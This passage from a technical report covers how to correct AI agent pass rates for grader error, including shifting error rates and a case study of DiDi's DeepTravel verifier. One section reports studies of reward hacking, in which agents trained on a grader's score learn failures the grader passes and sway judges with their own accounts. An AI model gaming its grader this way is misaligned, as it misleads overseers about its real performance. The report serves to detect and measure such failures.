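| Above 0.7 | 400 | 80 | 76 (95%) |

Replacing each run's score with its group's success rate and averaging over all runs gives a corrected pass rate of 57.5%. A single cut-off would have given a raw pass rate of 70% or 40%, depending on whether the middle group counted as passing.

Keeping the middle group separate also makes the estimate more precise. The 95% margin is 5.2 points with three groups, compared with 5.6 if the developer first merged the top two groups into a "pass" and then corrected the result, and 6.9 with the labels alone. Merging discards the information that a high score is much more reliable than a middling one.

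The three-group estimate extends the calculator method for verdicts, and Chen and colleagues describe the general form. A developer fits any curve that predicts the label from the score, averages its predictions over all the runs, and then adds the average amount by which the labels exceed the predictions on the labelled sample. The last step protects the estimate if the curve has the wrong shape. In one of their simulations, a judge's ratings of 1, 2 and 3 stood for unevenly spaced levels of true quality. All the corrected methods had reliable intervals, but flexible curves gave narrower ones than a straight line did.

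With 200 labels, three to five groups of scores are usually enough. Twenty groups would have about ten labels each, so their success rates would mostly reflect chance. The success rate for a given score also depends on how often the agent succeeds overall. A run that the same grader scores 0.7 is more likely to have succeeded if the agent usually succeeds than if it rarely does. A table that converts scores to success rates for one agent therefore shouldn't be used for another without new labels.

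### Several runs of the same task

All the margins so far assume independent runs, but repeated attempts at the same task are not independent, so the effective number of runs is smaller than the actual number. With *k* runs per task and a correlation of *r* between the outcomes of two runs on the same task, the variance of a simple average grows by a factor of

$$1 + (k-1)\,r$$

For 200 tasks with five runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. The 1,000 runs give about as much information as 333 independent ones, so the sampling margin on a raw pass rate of 50% is 5.4 percentage points instead of 3.1.

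Labelling several runs of the same task also widens the margin of error. If the 200 labelled runs come from 40 tasks with five runs each, the margin from the labels alone grows from 6.8 points to 11.8. Annotators with time for 200 labels should therefore label one run from each of 200 tasks if they can.

A bootstrap that resamples whole tasks, like the one for MobileJudgeBench, gives a suitable interval here too. For each draw, the developer recalculates the grader's error rates, the raw pass rate and the corrected pass rate.

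Fiedler recommends resampling whatever unit matches the design of the evaluation. If the labelled runs come from different tasks than the rest, the developer should resample the two sets separately. When comparing two agents on the same tasks, the developer should include the same tasks for both agents in each draw, so that unusually hard or easy tasks affect both alike.

### Success on every attempt

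A company may want to know how often its travel assistant would get a task right on every attempt, for example three out of three. The average pass rate is not enough to calculate this. An agent with a 60% pass rate will succeed on all three attempts at about 22% of tasks if its chance of success is 60% on every task, but at 60% of tasks if it always passes some tasks and always fails the rest.

Grading errors have a larger effect when a task counts as passed only if the agent passes all three runs. Suppose an agent always succeeds and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.80. If the grader's errors are independent, it will pass all three runs on only 0.80³, or 51.2%, of the tasks. If it rejects every run on the same 20% of tasks because the agent solves them with an unusual kind of plan, it will pass all three runs on 80%. A developer who assumed independence would then divide 0.80 by 0.512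 and get an impossible success rate of 156%.

False passes accumulate when the measure is success on at least one of several attempts. If the grader has a specificity of 0.95 and its errors are independent, an agent that always fails will appear to succeed at least once in three attempts on 14% of tasks.

The safest approach is to treat all three runs of a task as one item. The grader passes the item only if it passes all three runs, and the annotators do the same. The developer then measures sensitivity and specificity for these combined verdicts and applies any of the corrections above. This requires no assumption about independence within a task. Each item needs up to three times as many labels, but annotators can stop at the first run they are sure has failed, because one failed run fails the item.

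### What verdicts show without labels

Without labels, a developer can't infer anything about the true pass rate from a raw pass rate of 50% unless they make assumptions about the grader, and their conclusion will depend on those assumptions. For example, a grader that passed half of all runs at random would pass 50% of runs whether the agent was perfect or useless.

One option is to assume limits on the grader's errors. The corrected rate rises with specificity and, with a grader that does better than chance, falls as sensitivity increases, so the extreme combinations give the range of possible true rates:

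$$\frac{p+c_{\min}-1}{s_{\max}+c_{\min}-1} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{p+c_{\max}-1}{s_{\min}+c_{\max}-1}$$

If the developer assumes only that sensitivity and specificity are both at least 80%, a raw pass rate of 50% implies a true rate between 37.5% and 62.5%. Raising both minimums to 90% narrows the range to 44–56%. In the running example, the narrower range would miss the true pass rate of 60%, because the grader's sensitivity is only 80%.

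The limits need a basis, such as older labels from similar tasks or tests with inserted faults, although inserted faults may be easier to catch than an agent's own. Shen and colleagues' method has the same problem, because it calculates its ranges from labelled runs.

A developer who only wants to rank agents needs less information. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied when unlabelled judgements are enough to recover the true order of a set of models. For pass-or-fail verdicts, they are enough if the judge does better than chance and has the same error rates on every model. Under those conditions, a higher true rate always means a higher raw rate in the straight-line formula, so the developer can rank the agents without knowing the slope, but can't recover their true rates.

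With three or more grades, the same assumptions are generally not enough. Suppose a judge rates 100 runs by each of two agents as poor, fair or good, worth 1, 2 and 3 points:

| | Poor | Fair | Good | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, as rated | 30 | 30 | 40 | 2.1 |
| Agent B, as rated | 10 | 80 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Agent A, if the judge rates half of all poor runs "fair" | 60 | 0 | 40 | 1.8 |
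| Agent B, on the same assumption | 20 | 70 | 10 | 1.9 |

Agent A is better if the judge is perfect, but agent B is better if the judge rates half of all poor runs as fair. The judge treats both agents alike in either case, and we cannot tell from the ratings alone which case is true.

Vossler and colleagues prove this geometrically. In a three-grade system, the mix of ratings a judge gives an agent is a point inside a triangle whose corners stand for "all poor", "all fair" and "all good". The judge's typical ratings of truly poor, fair and good runs form the corners of a smaller triangle inside it, and the agent's true mix of grades depends on where its point lies within that smaller triangle. Without labels, the positions of the smaller triangle's corners are unknown, and different positions can reverse the order of two agents. With two grades, the triangles become line segments, and moving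 the ends of a segment cannot change the order of the points on it.

They suggest varying the assumptions about the judge and checking whether the ranking changes. On three of five benchmarks, the rankings hardly changed even when the judge's error rates were allowed to differ a lot between models. On MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.77, and on a mathematics benchmark it fell to 0.86. Allowing for uncertainty about the judge also made the intervals more reliable, though some still missed the true rank more often than they should. On the mathematics benchmark, 95% intervals contained a model's true rank 74% of the time, compared with 37% for an ordinary bootstrap.

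Another approach replaces the judge with experiments. Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, consider agents whose decisions have measurable but noisy effects, such as a change to an app that may increase its use. Nobody observes whether a decision was correct, but each experiment produces an e-value. This is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if a given hypothesis is true, so a large value is evidence against the hypothesis.

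Their method builds on earlier statistical work on estimating the proportion of true null hypotheses in a large set of tests. Here the hypothesis for each decision is that it was correct. In a simple version, with one e-value *e<sub>i</sub>* for each of *M* decisions and a weight *w* chosen in advance, an upper bound on the share of correct decisions is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max\bigl(1 - w(e_i - 1),\,0\bigr)$$

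A correct decision adds at least 1 to the sum on average, because its e-value averages at most 1, and an incorrect decision never subtracts from it. So the result is, on average, at least as high as the true share of correct decisions, and strong evidence against many decisions lowers it. A second set of e-values, which test whether each decision was incorrect, gives a lower bound on that share.

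Cho and colleagues applied the full method to two Claude models that each proposed up to 50 changes to speed up a Python package. They counted a change as correct if it cut the running time by at least 5%, and estimated that at least about 15% of Opus 5's changes were correct and at most about 11% of Haiku 4.5's. These bounds hold on average over repeated experiments, but the comparison used only one sequence of changes from each model, so it doesn't prove that Opus is generally better at this task.

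A travel company could use the method to estimate how many of an agent's changes to its booking page raised sales. The method does not apply directly to a grader's verdicts on itineraries, because a verdict is not an e-value. A developer could turn a verdict into an e-value by assuming that the grader passes at most 5% of failed runs. A pass would then count as 20 and a fail as 0, so failed runs would average at most 1. But only labels or other outside evidence can justify the 5% limit.

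## When the grader's error rates stop holding

Labels are expensive, so a developer who has measured a grader's sensitivity and specificity on one agent will want to reuse them for the next. Reusing them in the Rogan–Gladen correction is valid only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on the new agent's runs. Those rates can change when the new agent works differently, when the tasks change, or when the developer updates the grader. The problem is hardest when an agent learns from the grader's verdicts, because training then favours whatever the grader passes, including failed runs.

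### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose agents A and B both succeed on 60% of their runs. The grader's specificity is 0.95 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.90 for A and 0.75 for B. The grader will pass 56% of A's runs (0.54 + 0.02) and 47% of B's (0.45 + 0.02), although the agents succeed equally often.

This can happen even if the grader doesn't favour A. Suppose it passes 95% of successful short runs and 70% of successful long ones, whichever agent produced them. If 80% of A's successes are short and 80% of B's are long, the grader's average pass rate on successful runs is 0.90 for A and 0.75 for B.

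Correcting B's raw pass rate with A's error rates gives 49.4%, still more than ten points too low. Pooling the labels doesn't solve the problem either. With equal numbers of successes from each agent, the pooled sensitivity is 0.825, and the corrected pass rates are 65.8% for A and 54.2% for B. The gap between two equally successful agents grows from 9 points to nearly 12, because the correction divides it by a number less than 1.

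Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of this error for large samples:

$$B = \frac{\theta\,(s_a - s_0) + (1-\theta)\,(c_0 - c_a)}{s_0 + c_0 - 1}$$

Here θ is the agent's true pass rate, *s*<sub>0</sub> and *c*<sub>0</sub> are the reused sensitivity and specificity, and *s<sub>a</sub>* and *c<sub>a</sub>* are the grader's actual rates on this agent's runs. For agent B, the error is 0.6 × (0.75 − 0.90) / 0.85, or −10.6 points. Such an error can also reverse a ranking. If B's true pass rate were 65%, its corrected rate would be 53.5%, and it would rank below A even though its true pass rate is five points higher.

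Differences this large do occur. Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not repeat, an earlier analysis of three judges on web runs that Lù and colleagues collected. The judges' sensitivity was 84% to 88% on the shortest third of runs, but 18% to 48% on the longest third. Correcting each agent's pass rate with the judges' error rates on the other agents' runs gave results from 9.7 points too high to 18.6 points too low. Long runs probably differ from short ones in other ways, such as difficulty, so length may not be the cause of the lower sensitivity.

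Grading each run several times and taking a majority vote does not reliably fix the problem. If the grader passes one kind of successful run 70% of the time and another kind 40% of the time, a majority vote of three independent gradings passes them 78% and 35% of the time. The gap between the two kinds, which caused the problem, grows from 30 to 43 percentage points.

### Comparing two models with one set of error rates

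Fiedler also used Mistral Large's verdicts on exam answers to test whether the same grader error rates could be used for both Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
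| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In both subjects, the shared correction was further from the truth than the raw verdicts. In biology it put Gemma 33 points behind when Gemma was ahead, and its interval excluded zero by a wide margin. Using separate error rates removed this false confidence but gave an interval too wide to use. Only the last method got the direction right in biology, and even its interval missed the true difference.

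Fiedler recommends measuring Youden's J for each model and treating a clear difference as a warning against sharing one correction between models. This check would have worked in biology, where J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. In mathematics the values were 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that could have been chance, yet the shared correction still gave a wrong estimate with high confidence.

Comparing J alone can also miss a serious mismatch. Suppose the grader's sensitivity is ten points higher for a new agent and its specificity ten points lower. J depends only on their sum, so it stays the same, but both differences raise the pass rate. By Ameur and colleagues' formula, the corrected rate will be too high by 0.10 / J, or 12.5 points if J is 0.80. Developers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately. That requires labels for both agents, which removes much of the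 saving from sharing.

### New tasks

Error rates can also change when the same agents attempt different tasks. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of 1,019 labelled runs by agents that operate computers and phones. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the human labels on 89.7% of all runs, but on only 69.7% of a harder subset of 284. Its sensitivity fell from 91% to 70%, and its specificity from 89% to 70%.

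About 30% of the runs in the harder subset succeeded, and these figures imply that the judge passed about 42%. Correcting that with the error rates from the full set would give about 39%, still nine points too high. Sun and colleagues drew this subset mostly from runs on which their annotators had disagreed, so an ordinary change of tasks should reduce a grader's accuracy less. A travel company that adds multi-city trips to a service for simple return journeys could still find its grader noticeably less accurate.

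The judges' accuracy also depends on the platform. On the harder subset, they were most accurate on phone runs and least accurate on Windows runs. The web-trained version of WebJudge did poorly on the phone runs in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) shows how testing a grader on the cases used to adjust it can overstate its accuracy. The developers adjusted a judge's prompt until its verdicts exactly matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt matched only 51.9% of the time. The drop probably came partly from fitting the prompt too closely to the first 15 and partly from a different mix of cases in the full set.

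### Labelling a random share of the new runs

One possible solution is to measure the grader's error rates separately for each kind of run and weight them by how often the new agent produces that kind. Ameur and colleagues simulated this with 48 kinds, each a combination of one of four lengths, one of four task families and one of three levels of tool use. They counted a kind as covered only if it had at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. They compared the method with labelling a random 12% of the new agent's own runs.

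| Labels from earlier runs | New runs of a covered kind | Average error, reused rates | Average error, random 12% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 21% | 18.8 points | about 2 points |
| 1,200 | 42% | 15.8 points | about 2 points |
| 2,400 | 64% | 11.9 points | about 2 points |
| 4,800 | 81% | 7.7 points | about 2 points |

The old labels are spread thinly over 48 kinds, and many describe runs that the new agent rarely produces. The random sample avoids this because it comes from the new agent. Ameur and colleagues don't report how many new runs there were, so the comparison doesn't show which method needs fewer labels in total. The runs were also simulated, without live LLM judges.

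The estimator they used with the random sample is called augmented inverse-probability weighting:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{m}(v_i) + \frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}\bigl(y_i - \hat{m}(v_i)\bigr)\right]$$

For each of the *n* new runs, *m̂*(*v<sub>i</sub>*) is the chance of success predicted from the grader's verdict and features such as the run's length. *R<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if annotators labelled the run and 0 otherwise, φ<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability that the developer selected it for labelling, and *y<sub>i</sub>* is the label.

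As in prediction-powered inference, the first term averages the predictions over all the runs, and the second uses the labelled runs to correct that average. With a selection probability of 12%, each labelled run stands for about 8.3 runs (1 / 0.12). Suppose the predictions for 1,000 runs average 52%, and annotators label 120 of those runs. If the labels are on average 8 percentage points higher than the predictions for the same 120 runs, the estimate is 60%.

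Poor predictions don't bias the result, but a run's own label must not influence its prediction. To ensure this, the developer can divide the runs into five groups and make each group's predictions with a model fitted to the labelled runs in the other four. The developer must also randomly select the runs to label, with known probabilities, rather than label whichever runs look suspicious.

The developer can select uncertain runs with higher probability, as long as every run has some chance of being selected. But in another simulation, selecting every run with equal probability gave a variance only about 8% higher than the best possible rule did, so equal probabilities are a sensible default.

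Without new labels, the developer can report a range. In one of Ameur and colleagues' examples, 20% of an agent's runs were of a kind with no usable labels, and successes among the rest made up 44.5% of all runs. The true pass rate could therefore be from 44.5% to 64.5%. It was 52.5%. Applying the error rates from short runs to all the runs gave 43.1%, which is below the range.

### Selecting runs with the grader

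Developers often use a grader to choose among runs, for example to keep only good ones as training data. The share of chosen runs that really succeeded is the grader's precision, which is lower for weaker agents. Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and passes 10% of failures:

| Agent's true pass rate | True passes | False passes | Accepted runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% of runs | 7% of runs | 79% |
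| 5% | 4.5% of runs | 9.5% of runs | 32% |

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time overall may succeed only 5% of the time on the hardest tasks, so about two thirds of the runs the grader accepts on those tasks would be failures. Training on these accepted runs would reinforce mostly failed attempts on the tasks where the agent most needs to improve.

If an agent instead retries each task until the grader passes its plan, and the attempts are independent, nearly every task will eventually pass, but only 79% or 32% of the final plans will succeed.

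*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) found that more search can reduce success. A small agent shopped in WebShop, a simulated online store, while a reward model chose which partly completed runs to continue. The success rate was 19.5% when the search kept two runs at a time and tried two next actions for each, but 8.0% when it kept eight runs and tried eight actions for each. The paper suggests false passes or exploitation of the reward model as possible causes. A reward model trained on finished runs may also be poor at scoring unfinished ones. With a model trained to score each step, the same increase in search raised success from 30.5% to 62.5%.

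Choosing between versions of an agent has a similar, milder effect. Suppose a developer grades ten equally good versions, and their measured pass rates vary around the true rate with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest measured rate will be about 4.6 points too high on average. If chance caused the variation, grading the winner on new tasks will remove the excess. If the grader is lenient towards that version's style, the excess will remain, and only human labels will reveal it.

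### Training an agent on the grader's score

Training applies this selection thousands of times. At first the agent usually improves, because most of what raises its score also makes its work better. Later, it may find kinds of failure that the grader marks as success. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Suppose an agent starts with a true pass rate of 60%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. After training, the true rate is down to 55%, and more of the failures are of a kind the grader misses, so specificity is down to 0.70. The raw pass rate rises from 56% to 63%. Correcting it with the old error rates gives 68%, so the agent appears to have improved by eight points even though its true pass rate fell by five.

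Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

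They measured the amount of optimisation by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, which quantifies how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started. When the reward model picked the best of many answers, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the reward model. The true gain peaks at *d* = α / 2β and is back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, the formula is *d*(α − β log *d*). Larger reward models and more training comparisons delayed or reduced the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance.

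Random error in the scores would explain why the true gain is smaller than the measured one, but under simple assumptions it would not make true quality fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped improving them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model.

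These experiments concerned single answers, but the same thing happens with agents. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a small agent on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The method shares the name AgentPRM with Xi and colleagues' separate work. A reward model scored each action, and the game showed whether the task was done. With a reward model trained on 10,000 runs, the agent's success rate began to fall after 400 training steps, from 82% to 70%, while the average reward on validation tasks kept rising.

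Choudhury also trained several reward models on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree when the agent began to exploit one of them, but all their scores kept rising. Retraining the reward model on the current agent's runs worked better. The success rate rose from 64.9% to 88.1% over three rounds of retraining with more training data.

More recent studies have found the same divergence. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model rewarded a simulated robot for assembling a nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task, because the grader produced many false passes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a known preference in an LLM judge and kept an unaltered copy for comparison. In six of eight training runs,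 the model learned to exploit the preference. The altered judge's scores then kept rising while the unaltered judge's levelled off or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478, depending on the run, so a short trial without trouble is weak evidence that longer training will be safe. The tasks in this study called for single answers rather than agent runs.

An agent's own account of its work can also sway a grader, as Sun and colleagues found with their judges.

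Retraining the grader helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes WebRL, a system that addresses it by training its reward model on the current agent's runs. The survey still lists keeping judges reliable during prolonged training as an open problem.

### Warning signs

A developer can watch for several signs that old error rates no longer apply:

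- The training grader's score rises while rule-based checks, a second grader or human labels show no improvement.
- The agent's runs become much longer, use different tools or involve tasks that are rare in the labelled sample.
- The raw pass rate is clearly above the grader's sensitivity or below its rate of false passes. With constant error rates, only chance could produce this. For example, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 should not pass 85% of any agent's runs.
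- Choosing from more attempts raises the grader's score but not the share of chosen runs that people pass.
- The grader's verdicts change on a fixed set of old runs, which means that the grader itself has changed.

The error rates may have changed even if none of these signs appear. Large changes can also be hard to detect in small samples. With 100 labelled runs before training and 100 after, a fall from 82% to 70%, like Choudhury's, has a 95% margin of error of about 12 points, so it would be barely distinguishable from chance. With 200 runs before and 200 after, the margin is about 8 points.

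### When to collect fresh labels

The right frequency depends on how fast the agent and its tasks change, but a reasonable schedule might be:

| Event | Action |
|---|---|
| New agent or agent version | Label a random sample of its runs, ideally about 200 |
| New kind of task | Label a separate random sample of those runs |
| New grader model, prompt or software | Run the new grader on recent labelled runs |
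| Training on the grader's score | Label samples before training, at regular intervals and from the final version |
| No known change | Label a small random sample every month |

Replacing the grader is the easiest change to handle, because the human labels stay valid and only the grader's verdicts need updating. The labelled runs must still come from the current agent, or at least resemble its runs.

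A developer who recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after every run, and stops when the result looks decisive, has many chances to stop on an interval that misses the true rate. When Ameur and colleagues simulated checking ordinary intervals after each of 3,000 runs, all the intervals contained the true rate in only 53.5% of cases. The simplest solution is to fix the number of labels in advance.

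The alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stay valid however often the developer checks the results. It treats each new run as a bet against every possible pass rate, and excludes a rate once the stake against it has grown twentyfold. In the same simulations, the intervals contained the true rate at every check in 99.5% of cases, but they were wider. The method also assumes that the agent doesn't change, so each new version needs its own sequence.

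Between rounds of labelling, a second grader can give early warning that the first grader's error rates have changed. It should use a different underlying model and, where possible, different evidence, such as the results of code that checks fares and connections. The developer must not use its scores to train the agent, adjust the first grader or choose between versions, because the agent would then be optimised against the second grader too.

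If the two graders diverge, people should label a random sample right away. Agreement is less informative, because graders tend to misjudge the same runs. The best judges in Sun and colleagues' study had an average kappa of about 0.71 with one another, and a majority vote of the top three was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone. People should still do the scheduled labeling even when both graders' scores show steady progress.

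## A published estimate examined: DiDi's travel planner

Ning and colleagues built DeepTravel, a travel planner for DiDi, and published two pass rates for it that are about 20 points apart. DiDi released its business-travel assistant, Xiaodi, in June 2025 (Yicai Global, 2025), and Ning and colleagues put DeepTravel into DiDi's business-travel app the same month. In their September 2025 preprint, a learned grader passes 62.77% of the agent's itineraries for real customers, while in the revised paper for the 2026 KDD conference, human annotators pass 82.58%. Both figures are for DeepTravel-32B over the same three months.

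### How the verifier works

The agent can search for flights, trains, hotels, places and web pages, and can look up routes. It has at most eight turns in which to do this and write an itinerary. The grader, which Ning and colleagues call a verifier, is DeepSeek-R1 with prompts based on human-written rubrics. It grades each run in two stages:

1. DeepSeek-R1 checks the whole itinerary. The events must be in a possible order, the geography must be plausible, and the plan must do what the user asked. If it finds a violation, the run scores 0 and grading stops.
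2. If the itinerary passes, DeepSeek-R1 compares it with the tool response from each turn. The run scores 1 only if the itinerary is consistent with all of them.

The score is therefore a product of pass-or-fail checks:

$$r = w\prod_{i=1}^{t-1} u_i$$

Here *w* is 1 if the whole itinerary passes, *u<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the itinerary matches the tool response from turn *i*, and *t* is the number of turns, the last of which is the itinerary.

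Checking the whole itinerary first saves computation because it rejects many bad plans before the slower comparison. But the comparison starts from the tool responses, not from the claims in the plan. If an agent invents a hotel without searching for one, the comparison has no hotel response to check the plan against, and only the whole-itinerary check could catch the mistake.

Ning and colleagues used the verifier at every stage of the project. It filtered about 1,000 example runs by DeepSeek-R1, from which the agent first learned to use the tools, and rated the difficulty of candidate training queries. During reinforcement learning, it scored eight runs for each query, and training favoured the runs that passed. It was then used to estimate the trained agent's pass rate. Qu and colleagues, by contrast, kept LLM-based scores out of the reward for their own travel planner because they expected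 the agent to learn to game them.

Training can also repeat the verifier's false fails. When all eight runs for a query fail, the system stores the query and retries it later in case a better agent can solve it. If the verifier rejects every good plan for a query, the system will keep retrying that query as a hard case.

### Verifier estimates and human verdicts

For the preprint, human annotators judged 50 cases per agent. The table compares their verdicts with the verifier's verdicts on 6,224 real queries. The 8B and 32B agents started from the open-weight models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. "Examples only" means the agent had learned from the example runs but not yet from the verifier's scores.

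| Agent | Verifier | Humans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTravel-32B | 62.77% | 82% | −19 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.89% | 72% | −19 points |
| DeepTravel-32B, examples only | 50.03% | 66% | −16 points |
| DeepTravel-8B | 49.75% | 70% | −20 points |
| DeepTravel-8B, examples only | 40.00% | 58% | −18 points |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 26.72% | 26% | +1 point |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap for DeepTravel-32B. The verifier's figure has a sampling margin of about 1 point because it covers thousands of queries. The human figure is 82% (41 passes out of 50), with a margin of about 11 points, so a true rate of 63% would be well outside that range.

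The two columns cover different cases, though. The annotators' 50 cases mixed real queries with synthetic ones, in proportions that Ning and colleagues do not give. The synthetic queries were harder on the whole. The verifier passed roughly half of DeepTravel-32B's itineraries for them, with rates from 29% to 73% depending on the type of query. If half of the annotators' cases were synthetic, the verifier would probably have passed about 56% of the 50, which would widen the gap with the humans' 82%. The mixture could account for much of the gap only if the sample consisted mainly of easy queries.

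The same problem affects the apparent agreement on Qwen3-8B. The verifier passed only about 12% of Qwen3-8B's itineraries for synthetic queries, so on an even mixture it would have passed about 19%, whereas humans passed 26%.

A single pair of error rates could produce most of this pattern. If the human figures were the true pass rates, a verifier with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90% would come within five points of all six verifier estimates. Its errors would cancel at a true pass rate of 25%, so its estimates would be about right for the weakest agent and much too low for the strong ones. These error rates are only a fit to six uncertain points, and others would fit about as well.

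An all-or-nothing verifier could easily have such a low sensitivity. In one pass through the training queries, the agent made 12,883 tool calls. If it made eight runs for each of 500 queries, that is about three calls per run, which would mean about four checks. If each check wrongly failed 8 or 9% of good itineraries, independently of the others, the verifier would reject about 30% of them.

The verifier ranked the agents much as the humans did. In the table, only DeepTravel-8B and the 32B agent trained on examples alone are in a different order, and the verifier's estimates for those two are almost equal. The conference paper also gives human verdicts and synthetic-query results for seven more off-the-shelf models. Across these and the six agents in the table, the verifier's average pass rate on the synthetic queries has a rank correlation of about 0.86 with the human pass rate. The rankings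 differ on some close pairs, such as OpenAI's o1 and its open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. The verifier placed gpt-oss-120B higher, but the annotators passed 24 of its 50 cases and 27 of o1's.

DeepSeek-R1 was both the verifier and one of the agents, so it might have been lenient towards its own itineraries. The table shows no sign of this, as the verifier's result was 19 points below the human result for both DeepSeek-R1 and DeepTravel-32B. But with 50 human verdicts per agent, a moderate bias could go unnoticed.

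### The later check on 200 cases

In the conference paper, Ning and colleagues compare the verifier's verdicts with human ones on 200 cases and report 82% agreement. This figure is easy to confuse with the agent's human pass rate, which is also about 82%.

They do not report how many of the 200 itineraries were successful. Suppose that 164 were, or 82%. A grader that passed every itinerary would then agree with the annotators on exactly 82% of cases without detecting a single failure. The table compares it with two other graders that also make 36 errors:

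| | Passes everything | Equal errors | Only false fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| False passes | 36 | 18 | 0 |
| False fails | 0 | 18 | 36 |
| Raw pass rate | 100% | 82% | 64% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 89% | 78% |
| Specificity | 0% | 50% | 100% |

DiDi's verifier probably most resembles the grader in the last column, since it passed 62.77% of the itineraries for real queries, but the agreement figure alone can't establish this. The choice of column matters a great deal, because the Rogan–Gladen correction changes that pass rate to about 80% with the last column's error rates and to about 33% with the middle column's.

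Ning and colleagues then rechecked the human labels and found that 7% were wrong. They added these seven points to the 82% agreement and concluded that the verifier's real accuracy was about 89%, only four points below the annotators' 93%.

This adjustment assumes that all 14 wrong labels were among the 36 disagreements, so the verifier was right each time the annotators were wrong, and its correct verdicts rise from 164 to 178. If all 14 were among the agreements, the verifier made the same 14 mistakes as the annotators and was right on only 150 cases, or 75%. If the verifier was equally accurate whether or not the annotators had made a mistake, its accuracy would be about 87%.

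So 89% is the highest accuracy consistent with these figures, slightly above the 87% estimate. The true accuracy would be lower if the annotators and the verifier tended to make the same mistakes. Ning and colleagues do not say whether the double-check included cases where the two agreed, so it may have been biased by covering only disagreements.

### Seven criteria and one pass rate

Ning and colleagues state that an itinerary passes human evaluation only if it meets all seven of their criteria. The conference paper gives the share of DeepTravel-32B's itineraries that met each one in live use:

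| Criterion | What annotators looked for | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Correct places, dates, budget and purpose | 92.85% |
| Completeness | Flights, hotels and local transport, with consistent times | 98.04% |
| Feasibility | A schedule that a traveller could follow | 87.63% |
| Affordability | Bookable options, correct prices, compliance with company policy | 84.42% |
| Clarity | A fast response with understandable reasons | 92.16% |
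| Personal requirements | A match with the user's history and preferences | 76.62% |
| Factual accuracy | Nothing invented or logically inconsistent | 84.42% |
| **Final pass rate** | | **82.58%** |

The final pass rate cannot be right if annotators judged every itinerary on every criterion, because only 76.62% met the personal requirements. The reported figure also differs from the average of the seven rates, which is 88%.

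Ning and colleagues write that they sampled 200 cases from each evaluation set for human review. With 200 verdicts on each criterion, every percentage would be a multiple of 0.5, but none of the eight is. Either the sample had a different size or the number of verdicts varied. Annotators may have skipped some criteria for some itineraries, for example when a user had no known preferences.

Skipped criteria could fully explain the final rate only under narrow conditions. Annotators would need to have judged personal requirements on at most about three quarters of the itineraries. Otherwise, failures on that criterion alone would exceed the 17.42% that failed overall. Affordability and factual accuracy each had a failure rate of 15.58%, so nearly all the failures on those two criteria would also have to be in the same itineraries, unless annotators skipped other criteria too.

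Another possibility is that annotators gave a separate overall verdict and forgave minor faults. The verifier, which fails a run for any fault, would then look too strict.

Under the stated definition, the verifier's 62.77% could be too low or too high. If annotators judged all seven criteria on every itinerary, the share that met all of them could be anywhere from 16%, if each failure was in a different itinerary, to 76.62%. If the failures were independent, the share would be about 40%, and the verifier's figure would be more than 20 points too high.

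The annotators also considered evidence that the verifier did not have. The preprint's criteria required a response within 200 seconds and recommendations that took account of the user's history. The preprint's verifier prompts omit the response time, the user's history and the company's travel policy. The time limit probably mattered little for DeepTravel-32B, which takes about 25 seconds on average in live use. The missing history and policy could matter more. For example, a verifier without the policy could pass a hotel that the traveller's employer would not pay for.

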